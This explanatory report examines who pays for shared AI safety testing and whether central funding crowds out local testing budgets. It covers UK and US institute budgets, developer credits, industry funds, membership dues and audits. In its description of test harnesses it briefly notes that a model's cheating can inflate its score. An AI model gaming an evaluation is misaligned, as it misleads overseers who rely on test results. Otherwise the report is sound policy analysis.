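# Who pays for shared AI safety testing, and whether central funding reduces local spending

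## What is shared, whose budgets are at stake, and how displacement is measured

AI safety testing checks whether an AI model can do dangerous things, such as helping someone break into a computer network, and whether it fails in ways that hurt the people who rely on it. Developers, the companies and groups that build models, test their own products. Government institutes, universities and specialist firms also test them, as do some organisations that use AI, such as hospitals, banks and city councils. Much of this work overlaps because many of these organisations test the same few models, so governments and companies have begun to build testing resources that many organisations can share.

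Economists have long worried that when a central body provides something, the people who benefit may stop paying for it themselves. The central provider is whoever supplies the shared resource, such as a government institute or an industry fund. A user's local budget is what that user spends on its own testing. Displacement, which economists call crowding out, is the fall in local budgets that central provision causes. Central provision can instead lead users to spend more, which is called crowding in.

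### What a test consists of

To test whether a model can break into computers, someone writes a set of tasks, each with a way to tell success from failure. For example, a task might use a deliberately vulnerable server, and the model succeeds if it reads a file that only an intruder could reach. Software called a harness gives the tasks to the model, carries out the commands the model issues, records everything and calculates a score. An expert then has to read the records, because a broken harness can lower the score and cheating by the model can raise it. In red-teaming, which is less structured, people try to make a system behave harmfully and change their approach as they learn what works. A red-teaming facility supplies the staff, computing and secure premises for this.

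*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) lists what all AI safety testing depends on: computing power, access to the model, test data, tools for running and scoring the tests, and the funding, agreements and institutions that keep the rest available. Organisations can share nearly all of these, in different ways. Anyone can copy test questions and software. A shared evaluation suite is a maintained collection of both that several organisations use. A central provider can lend out secure computing and expert staff, and can publish results so that others don't need to run the test.

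Only the developer can grant access to an unreleased model. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quotes Lawrence Chan, formerly of the testing organisation METR, saying that outside testers have to stay on the companies' "good side". Developers can also test each other's models. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes an exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal tests on the other's public models.

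### Why cost favours sharing

Researchers could run older tests of language models on a laptop in a few hours, at almost no cost. HELM, a suite of tests that Stanford University released in 2022, was much more expensive. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that one run over 30 models cost $38,000 in access fees for the commercial models and required 20,000 hours on A100 chips, a type of data-centre processor, for the openly available ones. Anthropic and Microsoft reduced the bill by letting the researchers run their models free. This was an in-kind contribution, meaning support in the form of model access, computing credits or staff time instead of cash.

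Most newer tests evaluate agents, which work through a task in many steps, and each step costs money. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) reports a cost of about $40,000 to run nine models on nine such tests. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, puts the cost of running one agent once on PaperBench, a test of replicating 20 machine-learning papers, at about $9,500. It also estimates that repeating all of Kapoor and Stroebl's tests eight times, to see whether agents succeed reliably, would cost roughly $320,000. Researchers have shrunk question-and-answer tests by a factor of 100 or more without changing the ranking of models much, but the best saving so far for agent tests is a factor of 2 to 3.5.

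The saving from sharing depends on what is shared. Suppose a suite costs *F* to write and *r* to run on one model, and *n* organisations all want to test the same *m* models. Working separately, they spend a total of *n*(*F* + *mr*). If they share the suite but each run it themselves, they spend *F* + *nmr*. If they also share the results, they spend *F* + *mr*, however many organisations take part.

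If *mr* is $40,000, Kapoor and Stroebl's figure, four organisations repeating the exercise separately would pay $160,000 in running costs, and three quarters of that would go on duplicating existing results. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes a roughly similar case, in which a developer, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist each pay for overlapping runs. Because those runs are not identical, sharing results could cut the total by at most a factor of four. Reaching that limit would also require each of them to publish detailed records instead of the usual single accuracy figure.

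Writing a test can cost far more than running it. Chris Canal, head of the testing firm EquiStamp, told Axios that someone had asked his company for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, built on serious, undisclosed software flaws. Information about a single such flaw sells for $50,000 to $100,000. A test with ten of them would cost $500,000 to $1 million before anyone ran it, which is a strong reason to build it only once.

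Sharing through a public body is only one response to these prices. *The Price of Progress* (2025) argues that the prices have made independent academic testing prohibitively expensive and have favoured private firms such as Artificial Analysis, which can afford to test many models but publish only part of what they learn. Buyers can also purchase testing together through one contract or agency, which is called pooled procurement.

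### Public goods, club goods and secrets

How people pay for a shared resource, or avoid paying, depends on what kind of resource it is. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues) uses the standard economic criteria of whether one person's use leaves less for others and whether the provider can keep people out. One person's use of a public good leaves no less for others, and non-payers are hard to exclude. Open test software comes close to being a public good, and a thousand hospitals can download it without leaving less for one another.

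Blomquist and colleagues point out that the software still needs upkeep. Each user has a reason to free-ride by leaving the upkeep to others. Free-riding means benefiting from a shared resource while paying nothing, or less than the benefit would justify.

A secure facility is closer to a club good, something that many can share but whose owner can turn non-payers away. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), such infrastructure should ideally prevent testers from directly accessing the model's parameters (the numbers that make up the model) and developers from learning exactly which tests were run. Building it is expensive, but adding a second user costs little until the facility is full, when giving one user a slot means denying it to another. Expert staff are scarce from the start. Access to unreleased models is already limited in a similar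 way. Testers told Axios that they often share a single connection with a cap on its use, hit the cap quickly, and sometimes have days for work that used to get weeks.

Secret test questions don't fit the grid well, because they lose their value as tests once they are shared. If a question and its answer get into a model's training data, a correct response shows only that the model has memorised it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) measured how much of several published tests a model would reproduce when prompted with examples from them. One model, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, reproduced 96.3% of the programming tasks in HumanEval together with their reference solutions, and 80.1% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K.

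Keeping the questions private slows the damage but doesn't stop it. ARC Prize, which runs a series of reasoning tests, calls one of its hidden sets "semi-private" because testing a company's model means sending the questions to that company's servers. It requires the company to agree to keep no data, and it releases a new version of the test about once a year. Scores also reveal information about a test, since a developer who sees enough of them can tune a model towards it without seeing the questions. By 2024, testers had reported about 10,000 scores on one private set of 100 ARC tasks, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026).

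Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, put this loss of value into a formula. The power of a question to tell good models from less good ones is

*d* = φ(θ − *c*) × (1 − *z*)

where θ is the question's difficulty, *c* is the capability of the best current models, and φ is a function that peaks when the two are equal. The last term, *z*, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far developers or their models have come to know the question or others like it. A question with *z* at 0.5 has lost half its power. So questions wear out in two ways, as models improve and as more people use them, and replacements cost more each time because they have to be harder.

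Esposito and Zhang conclude that questions still in use should stay protected, the procedures around them should be open, and both should have sustained public or quasi-public funding. The formula is an assumption about how tests age, and nobody has fitted it to data on exposure. But it does point to a problem for anyone planning a shared resource. Canal's unpublished software flaws are about as expensive as test material gets, so there is a very strong case for building that test only once, but a central provider cannot hand it out freely. Truong, Wang and colleagues add that private tests create problems of trust because outsiders who rely on them cannot inspect them.

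### Local budgets can fall by choice or by deduction

If a central provider starts offering tests to hospitals, a hospital may look at what is on offer and choose to cut its own testing because the provider now does it.

The health ministry may instead pay for the central service by top-slicing, which means deducting money from hospital budgets before the hospitals receive them. Local spending also falls in this case, but the hospitals didn't choose to reduce it, and they are hardly free-riding, since they had to pay for the service.

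A funder can discourage voluntary cuts with a matching grant, which pays in proportion to the recipient's own spending, so a hospital that spends less on testing also loses central money. It can also impose a maintenance-of-effort rule, which requires recipients to keep their own spending at or above a set level. Neither remedy helps much against top-slicing, where the funder itself takes the money.

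### The displacement rate

Suppose a hospital group spends £100,000 a year on testing and receives free central services worth £60,000. The displacement rate is the fall in the group's own spending divided by the value of those services.

| Own spending afterwards | Fall | Displacement rate | Own spending plus central services |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100,000 | £0 | 0% | £160,000 |
| £70,000 | £30,000 | 50% | £130,000 |
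| £40,000 | £60,000 | 100% | £100,000 |

At 100%, total spending on testing has not risen, and the central provider has in effect given the group £60,000 for other purposes. The rate can also fall outside this range. If the group's own spending rose to £110,000, the rate would be about −17%, which is crowding in. If it fell to £30,000, the rate would be about 117%, and the group would have less testing than it had before the central funding.

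Both numbers in the division are hard to get. The fall has to be measured against what the group would have spent without the central service, which nobody observes. If the group was buying more AI systems and would have raised its testing budget to £120,000, then keeping it at £100,000 counts as a fall of £20,000, a displacement rate of 33%.

The value of the service is also hard to measure. Suppose the provider values it at £60,000, but half of the tests cover systems that the group does not own, so the group would have paid only £30,000 for the whole service. If the group then cuts its own spending by £30,000, displacement is 50% at the provider's valuation and 100% at the group's. In-kind contributions are even harder to value, since there may be no invoice.

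Top-slicing can produce any of these rates without any group choosing to test less. Suppose ten hospital groups, each with a £100,000 testing budget, lose £6,000 each to fund one £60,000 software suite that is worth £60,000 to each of them. Each group's own spending drops to £94,000, a displacement rate of 10%. If the money instead pays for expert staff, whose time the groups cannot all use at once, giving each group £60,000 of service means taking £60,000 from each. Own spending then drops to £40,000, a displacement rate of 100%. A researcher who sees only the budgets and does not know about the deduction will mistake this drop for free-riding.

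### When a fall is a saving and when it is a loss

If the group's own spending falls to £70,000, the displacement rate is 50%, whatever the missing £30,000 used to pay for. It may have paid for running published questions on a model version that the central provider now tests with the same questions and settings. The group loses little by dropping that work. Or it may have paid for checking how an AI note-taking tool handles the group's own patients, staff and record system, which the central provider has never seen.

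Central tests often seem to miss the second kind of problem. Weidinger and colleagues argue that evaluation cannot be "one size fits all", and they cite a count through December 2023 in which fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations considered how people interact with the system. Language is another gap. Adan and colleagues note that in a joint exercise that several national institutes ran in 2025, automatic scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A hospital in Nairobi that dropped its own Kiswahili checks because the joint exercise covered the language would be relying on some of the exercise's least reliable scores.

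Even true duplication has some value. A second team running the same test may catch a mistake in the first team's harness, and agents' results vary so much between runs that a single run is weak evidence. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites a customer-service test on which performance fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when measured by consistency over eight runs. A user with no testing budget left also cannot check the centre's work. I expect most duplicated runs to be worth less than new tests of something nobody has looked at, but that comparison matters only if someone spends the money on new tests.

 

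Budget figures alone are not enough to tell a saving from a loss. A study also needs a list of the tests run before and after the central service began, broken down by system, version, language and setting, and a record of where the released money went. It needs comparable hospitals that did not receive the service, to estimate what would have happened anyway, and a measure of whether faults are still being found. Reported incidents are a poor measure because a hospital that tests less may also notice fewer problems, so its record could improve even if it became less safe. A better check is to plant known faults in a copy of the system and see whether the central and local tests together catch as many as the local tests used to.

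## Budget records: how shared AI testing is funded now

Central providers' budgets are much easier to find than local ones, because governments publish what they give their testing institutes, while companies seldom report what they spend on testing their own models. We can't tell from central budgets alone whether central funding reduces local spending, but we can see who pays for shared testing now and how much. Each funding arrangement also has its own rules about who chooses the tests, what users owe and what happens if the funder stops paying.

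### Taxes: the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models, studies their risks and builds testing tools. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so ministers control its money. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the government's 2025 settlement, which planned departments' budgets several years ahead, gave the institute £240 million.

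The institute's annual budget was due to fall slightly under this plan. In the official table that DSIT (2025) published that October, the £240 million covers the four financial years from 2026/27 to 2029/30 at £60 million a year, 9% less than the £66 million the institute had in 2025/26. According to a footnote, the money is meant to "maintain current operations". Mint, an Indian business newspaper, calls AISI the world's best-funded agency for testing advanced models and gives its annual budget as about £66 million, which is right only for 2025/26.

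A flat budget also buys less as prices rise. With inflation at 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 would buy what £56.5 million buys in 2026/27. The cost of testing has probably risen faster than that because expensive agent tests have become more common.

The government reversed the cut in October 2026. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI, equal to half of its four-year settlement, and Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) confirms that the Chancellor included the sum in the Budget. AISI's annual budget would rise to £90 million if the Treasury spread the money evenly over the four years from 2026/27, or to £100 million if it did so over the three years from 2027/28.

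None of these sums is guaranteed. DSIT describes its figures as a guide, and says it will move money between years and "deprioritise" spending that does not produce the expected results. The British government can therefore raise or cut the institute's budget between settlements, and has already raised it.

AISI gives away much of its testing software, including tests in Inspect Evals, an open collection it helped start. Developers contribute model access and staff time. If a government closed the institute, anyone could still use the published software, but only volunteers, if anyone, would maintain it. The institute's staff would leave for other jobs, and any access it had to unreleased models would end.

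Some of those who benefit from AISI have lobbied for taxpayers to spend more on it. In *Budget Bytes* (2026), techUK, the trade body for the British technology industry, writes that it had asked for more AISI funding in its Budget submission, and calls the £120 million a "welcome win". A company might want this funding because it hopes to leave the cost of testing to others, or because it is willing to pay but thinks customers would trust a government tester more than one on its own payroll. The request doesn't show which of these motives techUK's members have, or whether any of them has cut its own testing.

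DSIT's estimate is more optimistic: each pound of public research spending is followed by an average of £2 in private research spending. That is a displacement rate of −200%, or very strong crowding in. But the estimate covers all public research, much of which gives companies discoveries they can turn into products. A safety test may give a company nothing new to sell and may even delay a sale, so there is little reason to expect the £2 figure to apply to AISI.

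### Taxes: the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has far less money. It was called the AI Safety Institute under President Biden and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports CAISI funding of $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years.

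MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal* reports that Congress set aside $55 million for NIST's AI research, including "up to" $10 million to expand CAISI, so the centre could receive less. CAISI already had that sum, so it's hard to see how the money would pay for an expansion. The same deal directed NIST to evaluate American and Chinese AI capabilities and foreign models.

Most of the larger figures that have circulated since are not money that CAISI can spend. Congress normally funds an agency in two steps. An authorisation sets out what the agency may do and how much Congress may give it, and an appropriation then provides the money. H.R. 9363, a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte that would write CAISI into law, is an authorisation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House science committee approved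 the bill unanimously in June 2026.

| Sum per year | Where it comes from | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | Appropriation for fiscal 2026 | CAISI received it |
| $20 million | H.R. 9363, fiscal 2027 to 2032 | The committee approved it; Congress would still have to appropriate the money |
| $100 million | Obernolte's amendment to H.R. 9363 | He offered it, then withdrew it |
| $100 million | Obernolte's AI bill of summer 2026, for 2027 to 2029 | House Republicans hope to pass it before January 2027 |

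The last row comes from *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), an article in the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti. The bill appears to be the wider package that Obernolte was drafting in June, according to Roll Call, which would also override many state AI laws. Some opponents of the bill may therefore not object to CAISI's budget. Its supporters also have little time, because Democrats take over the House on 3 January.

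The $100 million figure is not based on a cost estimate. Obernolte told the committee that nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needed, and a month later he repeated only that the right amount would be "closer to" $100 million. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that CAISI needed more, citing the difficulty of recruiting experts who can earn much more in private companies. H.R. 9363 also caps the number of "critical technical experts" the centre may hire. Obernolte proposed removing the cap, then withdrew that amendment too. If the cap stays, a bigger budget might be easier to spend on computing and contractors than on staff.

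Congress has not yet settled the appropriation for fiscal 2027. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the text of its Commerce Department bill on 12 November. Its official summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST and no separate figure for CAISI. MeriTalk put NIST's total in the 2026 deal at roughly $1.8 billion, though the two totals may not cover the same accounts. Until both chambers agree on a bill, $10 million is the only recent annual figure that has been funded.

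Congress must approve American funding every year, and a late vote can close agencies temporarily. The White House sought cuts at NIST for fiscal 2026, but Congress rejected them. The 2026 deal also bars agencies from cutting more than 5% of the staff or funding that support a programme unless Congress approves. CAISI therefore has some protection against cuts by the administration, but nothing prevents Congress from cutting its funding.

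At the exchange rate that the broadcaster CNA used in October 2026, AISI's £60 million is about $80 million, or eight times CAISI's budget. CAISI's funding stayed at $10 million for three years, with no sign of a cut in response to the British settlement. The United States may still be free-riding on Britain, since many of the leading developers are American and the United States benefits from whatever AISI finds in their models. The budgets don't show whether Congress would have given CAISI more if AISI had not existed.

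NIST also runs another kind of shared testing service. The American National Standards Institute's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) describes a closed environment, opened in July 2026, where researchers can volunteer their models for testing on data the models have not seen. The initial tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so the service mostly measures how well models perform. A safety suite could use the same arrangement, with the public paying to write the questions and keep them secret.

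### Credits and access in place of cash

Developers often support outside work with in-kind contributions. The largest recent example in Britain is the AI Biosecurity Lab, a new non-profit organisation whose first job is to use AI to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. Although the lab is not mainly a testing body, its budget clearly shows how in-kind credits differ from cash.

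The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* says the lab has up to £300 million in support. The government is providing £100 million. OpenAI is providing £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic is providing up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. HM Treasury's announcement describes the two companies' contributions as "up to £200 million in AI model credits", which omits Anthropic's technical support. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a London company that applies AI to biology, have also promised help, but its value is not stated.

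The lab can use its £100 million of public money to hire a virologist or rent a building, but it can use OpenAI's credits only for OpenAI's services, at prices OpenAI sets. Suppose the lab would have spent £20 million on the two companies' models if it had only cash. The credits save it that £20 million and let it run the models ten times as much as it would have chosen to. They are worth £20 million to the lab, plus the value of the additional runs, which may be large or very small.

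The gift has a different value again for the companies. To use invented numbers, if running a model costs them 40% of the price they charge, and they have computing to spare, then £200 million of credits costs them £80 million. If another funder then withdrew £20 million in response to the credits, the displacement rate would be 10% if we valued the credits at their list price, and 100% if we counted only the £20 million of cash they saved. A government that adds £200 million of credits to £100 million of cash and announces £300 million is using the highest of these valuations.

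Credits also affect which models a testing body can afford to examine. If one developer offers free use and another doesn't, the tester's budget goes further on the first developer's models. The developer can withdraw the credits at any time, perhaps just after an unwelcome result. A tester with enough cash could still buy ordinary access to a public model, but it could not buy access to an unreleased one.

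Rules can make this kind of support less voluntary. Fortune (2026) reports that the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act requires developers whose models could pose "systemic risks" to give external evaluators free access for testing. Free access removes the largest cost of testing a commercial model, but the evaluator still has to pay people to design the tests and read the results.

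The government also hopes to attract donations to the lab, so that "additional investment" can go into biosecurity over time. Donations might also displace other funding instead of adding to the total. A donor might give to the lab instead of a university group, and a future minister might treat the donations as a reason to give less.

### Pools that developers pay into

Industries have paid for shared safety inspection before. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) begins with a steam boiler that exploded in a German brewery in 1865. More than 20 entrepreneurs responded by founding an association to inspect and insure boilers, which grew into the TÜV inspection bodies that now check cars and medical devices. Boiler owners had a strong private reason to pay because inspections protected their own buildings and workers. An AI developer that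 pays for testing also protects itself to some extent, but many of the people it protects are strangers, who pay nothing. The precedent is therefore a good reason to think AI companies can organise a shared fund, but gives much less reason to expect large contributions.

AI developers already have a small shared fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several leading developers founded, announced its AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and a group of philanthropists. The fund makes grants for safety research, including work on how to test models. The Meridian Institute, an independent non-profit, ran it at first, and the Forum later took over. The change matters because Koivula and Tlaie cite the original arrangement as a precedent for keeping a fund at arm's length from the companies. The launch money is about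 equal to one year of CAISI's budget, and no rule obliges anyone to replenish it.

Koivula and Tlaie propose a much larger successor, the AI Assessment Fund. Each leading company would contribute perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, so the fund would grow as the industry builds more data centres. An independent non-profit would run it, with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, and an assessor that worked with only one company would have to rotate off after a set period.

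They estimate a contribution of $10 million to $50 million per company, based on capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. Spending has since risen sharply. After first-quarter results, the Financial Times counted about $725 billion in planned 2026 spending across Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, later put his company's plan at about $220 billion.

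| Capital spending used | Amount | Contribution at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest company in Koivula and Tlaie's range | $19 billion | $9.5 million |
| Highest company in their range | $100 billion | $50 million |
| Average of the four companies, 2026 plans | $181 billion | $91 million |
| Amazon, later 2026 plan | $220 billion | $110 million |
| The four companies together, 2026 plans | $725 billion | $363 million |

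The 2026 rows overstate spending on general-purpose AI development because they count all of this spending, though Amazon also builds warehouses and all four companies run ordinary computing services. If half of it counted, the four would pay about $45 million each. Their total of about $181 million would still be more than twice AISI's £60 million a year. Koivula and Tlaie seem to have used total capital spending as well, so the rows are at least comparable with one another.

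Capital spending is a strange base for the charge, though, because some of the most important developers rent their computing, and rent is an operating expense. According to CNA, Anthropic had more than $12 billion of operating expenses last year, and 0.05% of that would be about $6 million. If the fund counted only capital spending, Anthropic might owe even less, while the data centres' owners paid on its behalf and perhaps raised rents to recover the money. Charging developers on their total AI spending, including rent, would solve this problem, but the fund would have to avoid counting the same data centre twice.

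The bigger difficulty is that nobody has to join. Suppose four companies contribute $91 million each and one leaves. It saves $91 million, and the fund loses a quarter of its income. If the fund still tests that company's models and publishes the results, the company loses very little by leaving. The fund could test only the models of companies that pay, which would make testing a club good (a benefit limited to members) and give companies a reason to stay. But then a company with something to hide could avoid the programme's tests by not paying.

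Koivula and Tlaie suggest two ways of giving companies a private reason to contribute. Insurers could charge less to developers that undergo credible outside assessment, and liability laws could make developers pay for more of the harm their models cause. They accept that insurance would be difficult, since a failure of a widely used model could affect many policyholders at once. They also think the insurance discounts would need the support of liability laws, because a developer with no liability has little to insure.

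### Donations

Philanthropists have paid for much of the existing independent testing. METR, an American non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, relies on donations and has said it takes no payment from developers for evaluating their models, though it has accepted free model access and credits from them. Koivula and Tlaie credit philanthropy with filling the funding gap so far, but consider it too unpredictable and too small to support testing on the scale they want.

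The donor decides what to support, and users normally pay nothing. This can give a tester more freedom than it would have if a developer paid it. But some donors have ties to developers. Jaan Tallinn, one of the philanthropists who funded the AI Safety Fund, was an early investor in Anthropic. A tester with a single large donor depends on that donor's interests and wealth as much as a contractor depends on its main client.

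Grants also tend to pay for new work. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, Britain's AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) described the Alignment Project, a consortium that AISI uses to distribute up to £27 million for research on keeping AI systems under control. The money supports research projects, which have end dates. Maintaining a shared evaluation suite is ongoing work, because someone has to repair the harness each time a model's interface changes and replace the questions that have leaked. A donor may well prefer to fund a new suite that carries its name rather than continued repairs to an old one.

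When a donor leaves, the users could take over the cost, but they may not know that they need to because they've never had a bill. A hospital that uses a free test suite has no contract with its maintainers and might learn that the money had run out only when the software stopped working.

### Membership dues

Membership organisations charge their users an annual fee. MLCommons, a consortium of chip makers, cloud companies, AI developers and universities, began with speed tests for AI hardware and now also maintains AILuminate, a safety test suite for chatbots. Its members pay dues, and their staff help to write the tests in working groups. The AI Verify Foundation, which Singapore's government set up in 2023, maintains openly available testing tools. Its premier members help to set its direction, and it also has a much larger group of general members. Government support makes it less dependent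 on its members than a consortium funded only by members would be.

Members pay dues for a say in what the tests measure, early knowledge of changes and some credibility with customers. They could use the published tests without joining. Dues therefore work best when the private benefits of membership are large. These benefits are probably larger for a chip maker whose sales depend on a speed test than for a city council that only wants to check a chatbot.

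Suppose a suite costs $2 million a year to maintain and 100 members share the cost equally, at $20,000 each. If 20 of them decide that a vote on the tests isn't worth $20,000, the other 80 have to pay $25,000 each. Some of those may then leave too, raising the dues again. The consortium can stop this by cutting upkeep, charging large companies more or reserving part of the suite for members. Charging by size seems the fairest option, but it makes the consortium more dependent on its largest members, which may be the developers whose models it tests.

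If the members who pay for the tests also design them, they may agree on tests that none of them fails badly. Universities and public bodies in the working groups can object if they can spare the staff to attend. A consortium could also give outsiders the final say over questions and pass marks, but this could make membership less attractive to the companies.

### Fees and compulsory audits

When a developer hires a testing firm, payment is straightforward, and a developer that wants the test can't leave the cost to anyone else. But the firm's income then depends on the company it is judging. Koivula and Tlaie point to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while it was supposed to be auditing Enron's accounts. They add that studies of financial auditing have found that such incentives push results in management's favour.

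The least careful developers can also simply skip an optional test. Illinois's Senate Bill 315 addresses this by requiring outside audits and leaving developers to pay for them. Under such a rule, a developer can't free-ride by skipping the audit, but it can still look for a cheap, undemanding auditor unless the law also sets standards for the work or takes the choice of auditor away from the company.

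A compulsory fee doesn't necessarily pay for anything shared, either. Each audit covers *r*, the cost of running a test on one model, but someone still has to pay *F*, the cost of writing the test. If five auditing firms each write a private suite, their clients pay *F* five times. If the firms all use a free public suite, they free-ride on its maintainers. A small charge on every audit, paid to the maintainers, would solve this. So would requiring auditors to add the tests they write to a common collection, though firms would have less reason to write their best tests if they had to give them to competitors.

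The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse between developers and their auditors. It would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. A developer could no longer choose a friendly firm, and a firm that reported unfavorable findings would not risk losing its client. The proposal is also meant to give new auditing firms a steadier income, so they could enter the market without first winning over a large developer.

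AISI and CAISI test AI models, and no company appoints them, so the Federation overstates its case when it argues that safety claims about AI currently rest "entirely" on tests by companies or vendors they select. But AISI and CAISI need a developer's cooperation to see a model before its release, so the Federation is right that companies have a great deal of control over who looks at their products and when.

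The Federation's case for private auditors is partly legal. In its view, recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, which makes it less safe to rely on an agency to do the testing. Having private firms test under supervision would keep the technical judgements further from political pressure. But the same concern applies to the clearinghouse, which would also be a federal body. An administration that wanted lenient audits could pressure the people who accredit and assign the auditors.

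The opt-in fee has the same weakness as the AI Assessment Fund. Careful developers might join to show customers that they have nothing to hide, but careless ones could stay out and still gain from the public's greater trust in AI. If hospitals and government departments bought only from developers that had been through the clearinghouse, those that stayed out would lose sales. A law like Illinois's would work more directly by requiring every developer it covers to be audited, while the clearinghouse chose the auditor.

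The table compares these arrangements, with the two proposals judged on their design. The ratings are judgements about how each one usually works.

| Who pays | Stability | Independence from developers | Exposure to free-riding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxpayers (AISI, CAISI) | Medium: Britain plans several years ahead but can change course, and the US Congress votes each year | High on budget, lower on access to unreleased models | High between countries and among companies; taxpayers themselves cannot opt out |
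| Developers, through credits and access | Low: the giver can usually stop at will | Low | High: a developer can give nothing and still benefit from the results |
| Developers, through a voluntary pool (AI Safety Fund, proposed AI Assessment Fund) | Low to medium: large companies can leave | Medium if an outside body chooses the assessors | High unless the pool excludes non-payers |
| Donors | Low to medium: grants end and donors change priorities | Usually high, but some donors also invest in developers | High: users rarely pay |
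| Members, through dues (MLCommons, AI Verify Foundation) | Medium while membership has private benefits | Low to medium where developers pay and help write the tests | Medium: outsiders can use whatever the organisation publishes |
| Developers, through compulsory audits (Illinois SB 315) | High while the law stands | Low to medium if the developer picks the auditor | Low for the audit itself, high for the shared tests behind it |
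| Developers, through opt-in fees to a clearinghouse (proposed) | Medium: income depends on how many join | High if the clearinghouse assigns auditors and resists political pressure | High unless buyers or the law penalise staying out |

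## Observational studies: who tests AI systems today

Nobody appears to have compared organisations' testing budgets before and after they gained access to a central testing service. The closest studies count tests, such as those developers list when they release a model or those hospitals run on their own patients' data. Counts are a poor measure of spending, since one test may take an afternoon and another six months, but they can give some idea of whether local testing shrinks where outside testing grows.

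### Who runs the tests that developers publish

When a developer releases a major model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on how the model behaves and which safety tests it went through. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a preliminary study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, traced every test cited in 75 of these cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 tests themselves, an average of nearly five per card, compared with about two per card run by anyone else.

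Outside testers haven't taken over most of the work, but the internal share of tests doesn't show whether they have displaced any of it. Suppose a developer's card lists seven internal tests and three outside ones, an internal share of 70%. If the next card lists seven of each, the share drops to 50% even though the developer has cut nothing. The share would also drop to 50% if the next card listed three of each, but the developer would have cut more than half of its own tests.

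It's also unclear what an internal test costs the developer. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that the line between developing a test and conducting it is sometimes blurred. When a developer runs a free public test suite on its own model, someone else has paid to write the questions.

The same few organisations run the outside tests reported in different developers' cards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) names four specialised private evaluators, METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, alongside the British and American government institutes, and adds that only a few developers take part. Funding for outside testing is also concentrated. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that a small set of philanthropies, companies and governments recurred as funders significantly more often than chance alone would produce. If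 one of these funders withdrew, several developers could lose outside tests at once.

Some outside evaluators also receive money from the developers whose models they help test. If a developer hires one of these firms and cuts its own staff, it has moved its testing budget to a contractor. The number of internal tests would fall, but not because a central provider had displaced them.

All these findings depend on what developers and evaluators choose to disclose. System cards may leave out confidential government tests, which would make the share of testing done internally look too high. They may also leave out routine checks that a developer runs every week, which would make that share look too low.

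Outside tests replace so little internal work for practical reasons. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most outside evaluators have had no access to developers' live internal systems. They can test how a model responds to requests, but have much more difficulty judging whether the company's own safeguards would stop an employee, or an AI agent inside the company, from misusing it.

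Developers also say that outside testing doesn't substitute for their own. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, writes that outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" internal ones. Developers would say this whether or not they were cutting back, but the Forum's account of what assessors do is more informative. Some assessors check a developer's existing tests, for example by rerunning them, so the developer must already have done its own testing. Others supply expertise or extra staff that the developer lacks. These assessors seem more likely to displace a developer's internal work, because a company that can borrow a government's biologists has less reason to employ its own.

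### What developers have stopped reporting

Developers now report less about some subjects that outsiders also study. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 sources that appeared after release. Outsiders alone produced 211 of the later sources, developers produced 17, and another 20 covered both the developer's own models and other companies'.

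The researchers scored each report on seven topics: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups of people, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. Each topic scored 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little explanation, and 3 for results with enough detail to interpret them.

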